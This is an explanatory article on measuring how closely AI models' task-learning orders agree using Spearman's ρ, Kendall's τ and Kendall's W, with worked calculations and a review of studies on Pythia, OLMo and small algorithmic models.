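# Rank correlation for comparing the order in which AI models learn tasks

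## What does it mean to say that two models learn tasks in the same order?

An AI model's learning order is the sequence in which it becomes able to do a given set of tasks during training. A language model, for example, may learn to copy a string of letters early, to turn "run" into "running" later, and to do arithmetic in several steps only near the end, or never. To measure how closely two models' learning orders agree, researchers usually use a rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when both models learned the tasks in exactly the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

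### Training, checkpoints and tasks

A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that repeatedly adjusts these weights on the basis of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In one training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct tokens become slightly more probable.

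In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of language models that many studies of learning order use. They trained every model on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, which is 2,097,152 tokens a step and about 300 billion over the full 143,000 steps. Researchers can therefore measure training time in steps or in tokens.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Anyone who has the file can load it, ask it questions and score the answers as they would with a finished model, even years after training ended. The Pythia team saved a checkpoint before training began, ten more during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 per model. Researchers need checkpoints to measure learning order, so they either use model families whose developers publish them or train small models of their own.

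In these studies, a task is a set of test items of one type with known answers, and a model's accuracy on the task is the share of items it gets right. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 such tasks for *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* One asks for the "-ing" form of 179 verbs, another for the capitals of 184 countries, and another for exact copies of 20 strings such as "gTpigTHK". An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. Thirty-eight of the tasks are composite tasks, which chain simpler ones. For example, the model has to put "run" into its "-ing" form and then into uppercase, giving "RUNNING". Accuracy moves in larger steps on tasks with fewer items, and on a task with 20 items, one answer changes accuracy by five percentage points.

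### From accuracy curves to ranks

Testing every checkpoint on every task gives one accuracy curve per task and model. To put the tasks in order, a researcher has to reduce each curve to a single point in training. This is usually the emergence time, the first checkpoint, counted in steps or tokens, at which the model passes a set threshold on the task. An absolute threshold is a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, for every model. A relative threshold is a fraction of the model's own best or final accuracy on the task. The choice between them matters a great deal. Some tasks never pass the threshold during the observed training, so they have no emergence time. Liu and colleagues tie these never-emerged tasks for last place.

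Researchers often add their own conditions for when a task counts as learned. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six small models on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. Billa required an accuracy of at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row, so that a single lucky score would not be enough.

"Emergence" is a slightly unfortunate word here, because it has another meaning in the same field. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used "emergent" for abilities that stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some critical scale and then rise well above it. They compared models of different scales and were interested in the jump. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed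 individual models through training, and they also used the word for a jump, in which the probability of the right answer stays very small and then rises sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

Under a threshold definition, emergence can be gradual. A curve that rises from 0% to 100% at a constant rate still crosses 80% at some point, and that point is its emergence time. Liu and colleagues write that their key quantity is the relative ordering, "not the sharpness of emergence", and Billa calls the 50% rule a practical choice.

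The table below shows an invented example in which two models, A and B, are tested on four tasks. Both have checkpoints at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion (B) tokens, and the threshold is an absolute 80%.

| Model | Task | 10B | 20B | 40B | 80B | 160B | Emergence time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copy a string | 85% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 10B | 1 |
| A | Put a word in capitals | 40% | 82% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 20B | 2 |
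| A | Give the "-ing" form | 15% | 45% | 81% | 90% | 94% | 40B | 3 |
| A | Translate into French | 2% | 10% | 35% | 84% | 91% | 80B | 4 |
| B | Copy a string | 30% | 88% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 20B | 1 |
| B | Put a word in capitals | 10% | 35% | 62% | 83% | 88% | 80B | 3 |
| B | Give the "-ing" form | 8% | 30% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 40B | 2 |
| B | Translate into French | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 81% | 160B | 4 |

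Model B's translation accuracy is 55% at 80 billion tokens and 81% at 160 billion, so the emergence time is 160 billion tokens. Accuracy actually crossed the threshold somewhere between these two checkpoints, but finding out where would require another checkpoint in between. A relative threshold of half the model's best accuracy would be only 40.5%, so the emergence time would be 80 billion tokens instead.

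Sorting the four emergence times within each model gives the ranks. Both models learn copying first and translation last, but A learns capitals before "-ing" forms and B does the reverse. Five of the six possible pairs of tasks are therefore in the same order in both models. Spearman's coefficient, the rank correlation that most of these studies use, is 0.8.

### Why researchers compare ranks

Rank correlation uses only the order of emergence times because the raw times are hard to compare between models. The models that Liu and colleagues studied range from 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They come from four families with different training data and different training lengths. The Pythia models stop at about 300 billion tokens, while Liu and colleagues followed others up to a trillion. Training steps aren't a common unit either, because Billa's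 models train on 64 short examples per step and Pythia models train on 1,024 long sequences.

Emergence times can also span several orders of magnitude within one study. In Billa's experiments they run from step 100, for comparing two numbers, to step 56,000, for multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers. An ordinary correlation between such times depends heavily on the slowest tasks. For example, on the hardest versions of the eight tasks, Billa's model with 1.8 million parameters learned three at step 700, the next four at steps 800, 1,800, 9,100 and 10,500, and multiplication at step 54,000. The mean is about 9,800 steps, and multiplication alone contributes 83% of the total squared deviation from it (own calculation from Billa's table). An ordinary correlation between this model and another would mostly reflect whether the other model also learned multiplication very late, whereas a rank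 correlation would treat multiplication only as the last of the eight tasks.

Taking logarithms would also reduce the outlier's influence. But ranks have the added advantage of staying the same under any change in how training time is measured, as long as the order of events is preserved. A researcher gets the same ranks from steps, tokens or the logarithm of either, and so doesn't have to decide which is the right measure of training. However, ranks don't show how long a model took to learn a task or how far apart in training it learned two tasks.

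### Order, timing and final ability

People who say that two models learn alike may mean that the models learn tasks in the same order, that they learn them at the same time, or that they end up equally good. These are separate claims. In the invented example, A and B learn the tasks in nearly the same order, but B needs twice as many tokens as A for copying and for translation, and four times as many for capitals. B also ends up ten points behind A on both capitals and translation.

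If two models' emergence times match exactly on every task, their orders match too. Their orders can also match when the times differ, since multiplying all of A's emergence times by ten would not change its order. Roughly equal timing guarantees little about order, because when a dozen tasks emerge within a short stretch of training, small delays are enough to reorder them. Equal final ability guarantees even less, since two models can both finish at 99% on every task after learning the tasks in opposite orders.

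It is easy to cite a finding about timing or final ability as evidence about order. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple language tasks, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". Models of different sizes tended to develop these abilities at similar token counts, and all but the smallest tended to reach the same final performance. Tigges and colleagues connect the similar final performance with their choice of tasks that even small models can learn. Neither finding compares the order in which the models learned the tasks. The timing result also has exceptions. On the task of working out which of two people receives a gift, the models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest were slower.

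Baherwani and colleagues give reason to doubt that models generally learn a task at the same point in training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The runs at each size differed in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, models of the same size succeeded at different points throughout training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at the smaller sizes never did. These results may differ from those of Tigges and colleagues partly because Baherwani and colleagues mainly score a single prompt, while Tigges and colleagues average over 70 to 200 examples. But Baherwani and colleagues report that their findings also hold with several prompts,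 so I would not attribute the whole difference to method.

Two models can learn tasks in the same order even if they learn them at different times. Liu and colleagues claim that the absolute times differ from model to model, while "the ordering shows regularity".

### Who wants to know

Some scientists ask whether models learn in a common order during training. Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, compared four small language models that differed in their random starting weights, and concluded that they learn the same grammatical phenomena in the same order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined models' behaviour more broadly, using more than 1,400 checkpoints from three network designs. In all three designs, the models' predictions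 first tracked how common each word is, then which pairs of words tend to occur in sequence, then increasingly long sequences. These phases describe general behaviour rather than tasks that a model passes or fails, but they make a common order of tasks more plausible.

Liu and colleagues propose that skills emerge in a stable order across models, with composite tasks learned after their components. They suggest that if the order is stable, developers could test checkpoints against it to see whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule, which would be useful because training runs can cost millions of dollars.

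The other group is evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and hope that one capability will warn them of another. Developers and regulators often define risk thresholds by test results, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes these thresholds as early warnings or red lines. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes standard tests for "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model needs in order to have a dangerous one. If the smaller skills reliably come first, finding them gives evaluators advance warning. An evaluator who has seen that order in one model needs some reason to expect it in the next, and a high rank correlation between models seems to provide one.

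Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a precursor capability can warn of a dangerous one only if it comes first and the gap between them is large enough. They doubt that either condition is assured. Some third factor might produce both capabilities at once, or the gap might be shorter than the interval between two rounds of testing. Rank correlation compares the order in which capabilities appear but doesn't measure the gap between them, so it could provide only part of the evidence for such a warning.

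Two signals can rank events equally well but differ greatly in how far ahead they predict them. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and different seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. Howe ranked training runs rather than tasks, but the same problem arises with tasks. The two signals were the formation of an internal component that this ability builds on and a drop in the model's overall prediction error. Both ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.977 in each case. The median warning time was 975 steps for the internal component and 50 steps for the drop in error.

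## How do Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients turn two orders into one number?

Spearman's coefficient, written ρ (rho), depends on how far each task's rank moves between the two models. Kendall's coefficient, written τ (tau), depends on how many pairs of tasks the two models learned in the same order. Both are 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For other orders they usually differ, often by a lot, so a reader needs to know which one a study reports.

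### Spearman's ρ

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed correlating ranks in 1904, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. The modern form, ρ, is the Pearson correlation with ranks in place of the original values, as de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) explain in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*. Each task has a rank in each model, and subtracting the mean rank from each gives two deviations per task. These two deviations are multiplied for each task and the products are added up. ρ is that sum divided by the square root of the product of the two models' sums of squared deviations.

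In the invented example of models A and B, the four tasks have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 in A and 1, 3, 2, 4 in B. The mean rank is 2.5, so A's deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and B's are −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each task's two deviations gives 2.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 4. Each model's squared deviations add up to 5, so ρ = 4/5 = 0.8.

Many textbooks give a shorter formula instead, in which n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks:

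ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, two tasks move by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 again.

The shortcut works because, without ties, both models' ranks are the whole numbers from 1 to n. The squared deviations of these numbers from their mean add up to V = n(n² − 1)/12. Subtracting the same mean from both of a task's ranks doesn't change their difference, so d is also the difference between the task's two deviations. Squaring d and adding over all tasks gives Σd² = 2V − 2P, where P is the sum of products from the Pearson formula. Solving for P and dividing by V gives ρ = 1 − Σd²/(2V), which is the shortcut.

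This argument fails when tasks are tied. Tied tasks usually get the average of the ranks they occupy, so two tasks that share second and third place both get 2.5. The mean rank stays the same, but each group of t tied tasks lowers the sum of squared deviations by (t³ − t)/12. The shortcut still uses V for both models, so it no longer gives the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

With one or two small ties the error is negligible, but it can be large when a model fails to learn many of the tasks. Suppose that model A learns eight tasks at eight different times, while model B learns only the task that A learned last. B's other seven tasks tie for places 2 to 8, so each gets rank 5. The shortcut gives exactly 0, as if the two orders were unrelated, while the Pearson formula gives −0.58. If B learned none of the eight, all its ranks would be 4.5 and the shortcut would give 0.5, even though the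 correlation is undefined. B's ranks wouldn't vary, so the Pearson formula would divide by zero. The Pearson formula is therefore the right one to use when tasks that never emerged are tied for last place, as Liu and colleagues do.

### Kendall's τ

Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient that is "easy to calculate and has a natural interpretation". It starts from pairs of tasks. A pair is concordant if both models learned the same one of the two tasks first, and discordant if they learned them in opposite orders. With n tasks there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant and D are discordant, then without ties

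τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Models A and B have five concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so τ = 4/6 = 0.67.

Kendall's τ has a natural interpretation in terms of probability. In *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, Urbano and Marrero (2017) describe the fraction of concordant pairs as the probability that both rankings put two randomly chosen items in the same order. If that fraction is p, then τ = 2p − 1. A τ of 0.67 therefore means a five-in-six chance that both models learn two randomly chosen tasks in the same order, and a τ of 0 means a one-in-two chance.

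Ties need more thought here than they do for ρ, because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Kendall (1945) took up the problem in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, and there are now two standard versions of the coefficient. Both leave tied pairs out of the numerator. The first, τ-a, still counts them in the denominator, so it can't reach 1 if there are any ties. The second, τ-b, removes them from the denominator separately for each model:

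τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the total number of pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs tied in the first model, and T₂ is the number tied in the second.

Urbano and Marrero explain that τ-a suits comparing an observer's ranking with a true order that has no ties, where the observer should not have tied any items either, and that τ-b suits comparing two observers when neither ranking is the truth. Comparing two learning orders normally calls for τ-b, since neither model's order is the correct one.

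Even so, a tie between emergence times seldom means that a model learned two tasks at the same moment. Kendall distinguished ties between things that really are indistinguishable from ties between things whose difference the observer can't detect, and most ties in learning orders are of the second kind. Two tasks that pass the threshold at the same checkpoint might have passed it at different steps since the previous one, and two tasks that never emerged might have emerged in a definite order if training had continued. τ-b treats these pairs as missing information about the order, which seems right to me, but it can't recover that information.

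### A worked example with eight tasks

The table compares the smallest and largest of Billa's six models, which have 405,000 and 151 million parameters. It uses the middle of the three difficulty levels, where the models compare two-digit numbers and sort lists of five, for example. The emergence times come from the full table in the paper's appendix.

| Task | Smallest model: step | Rank | Largest model: step | Rank | d | d² |
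|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 400 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 700 | 2.5 | 400 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse | 700 | 2.5 | 400 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 900 | 4 | 900 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Sort | 1,100 | 5 | 500 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 6 | 2,600 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 7 | 3,500 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 8 | 3,400 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

(Parity means deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Modular arithmetic means calculating with remainders after division.)

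Spearman's ρ uses each model's sum of squared deviations from the mean rank, which is 4.5. Without ties, eight ranks would give 8 × 63/12 = 42. Each model has one tie between two tasks, which lowers the sum by (2³ − 2)/12 = 0.5, to 41.5. The products of the two models' deviations, in the order of the table, are 12.25, 4, 4, −0.25, −0.25, 2.25, 8.75 and 8.75, which add up to 39.5. Hence ρ = 39.5/41.5 = 0.952. The shortcut gives 1 − 24/504 = 0.952, a difference of only about 0.0006 here.

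Kendall's τ-b uses the 28 pairs of tasks. Copying and reversing tie in both models. Parity and sorting are discordant, because the small model learned parity first and the large one learned sorting first. Modular arithmetic and multiplication are also discordant. The other 25 pairs are concordant. Each model has one tied pair, so τ-b = (25 − 2)/√(27 × 27) = 23/27 = 0.852. A pair chosen at random from the 27 untied pairs has a 25/27, or 93%, chance of being in the same order in both models.

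One of the two disagreements comes from a gap of only 100 steps between multiplication and modular arithmetic in the large model. If multiplication had emerged 100 steps later, the two tasks would have tied for places 7 and 8 in that model, each with rank 7.5. There would still be 25 concordant pairs but only one discordant pair, and τ-b would be 24/√(27 × 26) = 0.906. ρ would rise to 0.970. With eight tasks, a delay of 100 steps on one task in one model can change τ-b by about 0.05.

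The result also depends on the version of the paper. The figures above come from the current version, where a task counts as learned at 50% accuracy. In the first version, published in February 2026 as *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, the threshold was only 10%, and the largest model had 85 million parameters. At the middle difficulty level, that model learned copying, reversing, comparing and parity at step 200, so six of its 28 task pairs were tied. Comparing its order with the smallest model's gives ρ = 0.87 and τ-b = 0.74. In the current version, the same two model sizes give 0.95 and 0.89 (own calculation from both versions' appendix tables).

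### Why τ is usually the smaller number

In the worked example, ρ is 0.95 and τ-b is 0.85 for the same two orders. They differ because ρ gives much less weight to a disagreement about two neighbouring tasks than to one about two distant tasks, whereas τ weights every disagreement equally.

When there are no ties, Kendall's τ equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that are discordant. Spearman's ρ uses the same formula but weights each pair by the number of places between its two tasks in one model's order. With eight tasks, a pair of neighbours has weight 1, and the pair made up of the first and last tasks has weight 7. For n tasks, the weights of all the pairs add up to n(n² − 1)/6, which is 84 for eight tasks.

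In Billa's two models, both discordant pairs consist of neighbouring tasks. They make up 2 of the 28 pairs, or 7%, but only 2 of the 84 units of weight, or 2.4%. When two orders broadly agree, their disagreements tend to be like this, because tasks that emerge close together change places more easily than tasks that emerge far apart. The weighted share of discordant pairs is then smaller than the unweighted share, so ρ is higher than τ.

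The next table shows both coefficients for eight tasks without ties (own calculation). In each row, one model's order is 1 to 8 and the other's differs from it as described.

| Difference between the two orders | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One pair of neighbours swapped | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| All four pairs of neighbours swapped (2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7) | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| The last task moved to first place | 0.33 | 0.50 |
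| Complete reversal | −1 | −1 |

In the fourth row, τ is larger than ρ. Moving the last task to the front reverses only seven pairs, but several of these are far apart, and ρ gives the most distant pairs the most weight. A task could easily move this far in practice, for instance if one model's training data contained thousands of worked multiplications and the other's contained none. A τ well above ρ therefore suggests that one or a few tasks are far out of place.

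Some families of data do guarantee the usual direction. *A sharp inequality for Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ of Extreme-Value Copulas* (2018) proves that τ can't exceed ρ for one class of distributions, which statisticians use to model the joint extremes of two quantities. The more familiar case is the normal distribution. If two quantities are jointly normal with Pearson correlation r, then de Winter and colleagues give the values that ρ and τ would have in an infinitely large sample:

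ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

For r = 0.8, ρ is 0.79 and τ is 0.59. When the correlation is weak, ρ is about one and a half times τ. Emergence times may not follow a normal distribution, so these formulas can't convert one study's τ into another's ρ. But they show that a τ of 0.59 and a ρ of 0.79 can describe equally strong agreement, so these numbers alone don't show that one study found a weaker common order.

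The gap between ρ and τ is smaller when there are few tasks, because the average observed ρ falls while the average observed τ does not. For samples of n observations from a normal population, De Winter and colleagues give the average ρ as (3τ + (n − 2)ρ)/(n + 1), where τ and ρ are the values in the whole population. With r = 0.8, the average observed ρ is 0.69 for five observations and 0.76 for twenty. For eight, the formula gives 0.72. If the tasks in a study are a random sample from a much larger set, a ρ from only a few tasks will tend to understate a strong agreement in the larger set. This average effect is modest, and chance variation between small sets of tasks is usually a bigger problem.

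### Which one to use

Rider (1952) explained both coefficients in *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, a report for the US Air Force, and concluded that "on the whole, Kendall's coefficient is to be preferred". There is a good case for this view when comparing learning orders, because a developer who wants to know whether one skill will come before another is asking about a pair of tasks, and Kendall's τ is calculated from pairs.

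Spearman's ρ has an advantage if large displacements matter more than small ones. Two tasks that emerge 100 steps apart may swap places for no interesting reason, and a researcher may want that swap to count less than one between the earliest and latest tasks. However, ρ measures displacement in ranks, not training steps.

Reporting both coefficients takes almost no extra work. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) reported both when they tested whether a small subset of a benchmark's questions can predict how models rank on the whole benchmark. Studies of learning order could do the same and also publish the emergence times, so that readers can compute either coefficient and see which tasks changed places.

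### More than two models

With six models there are 15 pairs of models, and so 15 values of ρ. Researchers often report their mean. Another option is Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, which measures the agreement among all the models at once. To compute it, add up each task's ranks over all m models. If the models agree perfectly, the totals are as far apart as they can be, because one task always gets rank 1 and another always gets rank n. If the models disagree, high and low ranks cancel and the totals are closer together. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Without ties,

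W = 12S / (m²n(n² − 1))

The denominator scales W to be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when all the totals are equal. The correction for ties subtracts m(t³ − t) from the denominator for each group of t tied tasks in each model.

Rider gives an example with three judges and five objects:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge Y | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
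| Judge Z | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 13 |

The mean total is 9, so S = 1 + 0 + 16 + 1 + 16 = 34, and W = 12 × 34/(9 × 5 × 24) = 0.38. The orders agree less than this value might suggest. The pairwise values of ρ are 0.4 for X and Y, −0.3 for X and Z, and 0.1 for Y and Z, and their mean is only 0.07.

The two summaries are in fact the same information on different scales. When there are no ties,

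mean ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The formula follows from expanding S. Each task's total differs from the mean total by the sum of its m deviations from the mean rank. When these sums are squared and added over all tasks, the squared terms contribute V for each model, or mV altogether. The cross terms contribute ρV for each ordered pair of models, or m(m − 1)V times the mean ρ. So S = mV(1 + (m − 1) × mean ρ). Dividing by m²V, the largest possible value of S, gives W = (1 + (m − 1) × mean ρ)/m, which rearranges to the formula.

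If the models' orders are unrelated and the mean ρ is 0, W is therefore 1/m rather than 0. That is 0.5 for two models and 0.33 for three. W can't be negative, because more than two models can't all have opposite orders. If X's order is the reverse of Y's, Z's can't be the reverse of both. The mean ρ can be negative, but not below −1/(m − 1), so with six models its minimum is −0.2. A reader needs to convert W to a mean ρ before comparing it with other studies' results.

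For all six of Billa's models at the middle difficulty level, W is 0.972 after correcting for ties, and the mean ρ is 0.966 (own calculation). Rider notes that sorting the objects by their total ranks gives the best least-squares estimate of a common order. For Billa's tasks, this puts modular arithmetic last with a total of 45 and multiplication just before it with 44.5. Three of the models learned modular arithmetic last and the other three learned multiplication last, so the orders can differ in places even when W is 0.97.

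## What have studies of language models found about shared learning order?

Most researchers who have looked for a shared learning order have found one, although the orders usually match less closely across language models than they did across Billa's six small models. In the broadest comparison, Liu and colleagues found a mean Spearman's ρ of 0.81 between models from four families. Earlier researchers mostly made slightly different comparisons, either of two models' accuracy at the same stage of training or of repeated runs of a single model.

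### Ten models from four families

Liu and colleagues used OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, OLMo-3 with 7 billion, four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion, and Amber and Crystal, with 7 billion each. Although Amber and Crystal both come from the LLM360 project, Crystal's training data contains more code and Amber's more ordinary language. They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training, on 53 simple tasks and the 38 composite ones, with an absolute threshold of 80%.

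The models learned the tasks in broadly the same order. Copying and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to came first. Changing between capitals and lower case came next, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The harder tasks and many composite ones were learned last or not at all. Across the 45 pairs of models, ρ ranged from 0.64, for the largest OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia, to 0.93, for pairs of the larger OLMo models. This agreement is much weaker with relative thresholds than with the absolute one.

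Sorting the 45 values by family and by size gives these means (own calculation from the paper's table of correlations):

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10 | 0.82 |
| Different families | 35 | 0.81 |
| Both with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer | 3 | 0.88 |
| Both with 2.8 billion parameters or more | 21 | 0.86 |
| One from each size group | 21 | 0.75 |

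Models from the same family agree hardly any better on learning order than models from different families, but models of similar size agree clearly better than a small and a large one. For example, OLMo-2 1B has a ρ of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which has a different developer and different training data, but only 0.72 with OLMo-2 13B. One possible reason is that small models never learn many of the harder tasks, so these tasks tie for last place, while a large model learns them one after another. The comparison includes only three small models, so the size effect is less certain than the table might suggest. But the result for families is good evidence that the order doesn't depend much on the details of one developer's data.

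The evidence that composite tasks come after their components is weaker. Liu and colleagues report 76 cases. The composite emerged no earlier than its components in 54 cases (71%), before one component in 19, and before both in three. They call the last two outcomes weak and strong inversions. They don't explain why there are 76 cases, which is twice the number of composite tasks. Their stated plan to check every combination of composite, component and model would give far more.

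"No earlier" is also an easy condition to meet, because ties count as successes and a composite task that never emerges always satisfies it. Fourteen of the 38 composite tasks involve reversing a word, and Liu and colleagues mention that accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. If these tasks are among the 54 cases, they provide little evidence about the order in which models acquire skills.

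Some of the inversions may also have mundane explanations. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. In the simple version of this task, the model sees a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while in the composite versions it has to find the first letter of a single word, so the simple version may be harder in this respect.

### Inconsistent numbers in the paper

The April 2026 text of the paper is inconsistent about how many models and tasks it covers. Its description of the method lists nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but the main table includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B, and has 45 pairs. The appendix, which repeats the comparison with other thresholds, again uses nine models and 36 pairs. This mismatch is harmless, because leaving Pythia 2.8B out of the main table changes the mean ρ only from 0.81 to 0.82 (own calculation).

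The inconsistent number of tasks is a more serious problem. The text describes 91 tasks, but the comparisons in the appendix use between 93 and 107 per pair of models. The appendix also plots an accuracy curve for each task, and the plots for Amber add up to 107 tasks, including 15 in groups labelled only "other". One legend includes "fact_extraction" and "logical_ops", which are names of task groups in the task list. Those two curves may be averages of tasks that also have their own curves. If so, the appendix counts some skills twice, which could make two orders look more alike. Liu and colleagues don't say how many tasks are behind each value in the main table.

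The spacing of the checkpoints is also unclear. Liu and colleagues describe it as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. These problems don't overturn the main result, since a few errors in the list would not eliminate a ρ of about 0.8 over some ninety tasks. But for anyone reusing the figures, the released data is a safer source than the text.

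Liu and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy curves from the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity while the model answered correctly and used it as a numerical description of each task. They then predicted a composite task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar descriptions. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This measure doesn't reflect whether the predicted curve is too high or too low, but the average error was also moderate, at 7 to 20 percentage points. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the error rose by 13.5 points on average, so composite tasks have something in common that their components lack. These results make an orderly learning process more plausible, but they relate tasks within a single model and don't test whether another model follows the same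 order.

### From single images to grammar

Some of the earlier evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) looked for a shared order in which networks learn individual examples. They trained the same kind of network many times and gave each image an accessibility score, the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over the stages of training. An image that most networks learn early has a high score.

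On ImageNet, a standard collection with more than a million training photographs, the scores from two groups of 13 networks with the same design had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between two different modern designs, and 0.87 between a modern design and an older one that made almost twice as many errors. The stronger networks first learned the images that the weaker ones could learn, then learned others. Hacohen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text, when 100 networks learned to sort programming questions by topic.

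These coefficients are high partly because each score is an average over several networks. Averaging removes much of the chance variation between runs, so the coefficient for two single networks would probably be lower.

Hacohen and colleagues also found cases where the shared order disappears. They built artificial image classes that differed only in the colour and orientation of striped patches, and networks learned these in different orders. When they gave real images random labels, the networks memorised all of them, but again in no common order. A different kind of learning algorithm, which combines many simple classifiers, learned ordinary images in an order that correlated with the networks' order at only 0.35. So neither the data nor the use of neural networks is enough on its own to guarantee a shared order.

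The same three researchers and a fourth colleague then studied the question in language models. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 67 grammar tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. One sentence in each pair contains an error, and the model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. At any checkpoint, a model has 67 accuracies, which the researchers call its performance vector. They computed the Pearson correlation between two models' vectors, and report that Spearman's coefficient leads to similar conclusions.

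Four small models with different seeds had highly correlated vectors from about 10,000 steps onwards. The researchers also matched checkpoints by how well the models predicted text, and found a correlation above 0.9 between this design and one with three times as many layers. The correlation with finished models of other designs was between 0.6 and 0.8. Changing the training text lowered the correlation more than changing the seed did, although the difference shrank during training.

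However, two models' accuracies can correlate even if the models learned the tasks in different orders. Suppose two models both score 95%, 80% and 60% on three tests at some checkpoint. Their accuracies match perfectly, but one model may have reached 80% on the first test long before it did on the second, while the other did the reverse. This problem is even greater in the comparison with finished models.

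These researchers repeated the comparison throughout training, which brings it much closer to a comparison of learning order. Two models with identical accuracies at every checkpoint would pass any accuracy threshold on the tests in the same order. But with a correlation of 0.9, tests with similar accuracies could easily come in a different order in each model. The study shows directly that the models were good and bad at the same grammar at the same stage. It is reasonable to infer that they also learned the grammar in the same order, at least for tests that differ a lot in difficulty.

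The researchers also found that two models' vectors were most alike when their average accuracies were closest. As the smaller model improved, its correlation with a fixed checkpoint of the larger one rose until their averages matched, then fell. They concluded that a model's average accuracy is nearly enough to predict which grammar it has learned. This did not hold for older models that predict words from counts of five-word sequences, which could match a neural network's average accuracy but do well on different tests.

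### Repeated runs of one model

If a common order exists, it should be easiest to find among models that differ only in their random seed. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, looked for one in such models by ranking actual learning times. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the same Wikipedia text, with different starting weights and different orderings of the data. They tested each copy every 100 training steps on 96 sets of sentence pairs, called probes, which mostly cover grammar.

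All 48 copies finished above chance on 64 of the probes. For each copy, Evanson and colleagues ranked these 64 by how many steps the copy took to reach 90% of its final accuracy on each, and correlated the ranks for every pair of copies. The mean correlation over the 1,128 pairs was 0.743, so the order varied considerably between copies even though they had the same design and text.

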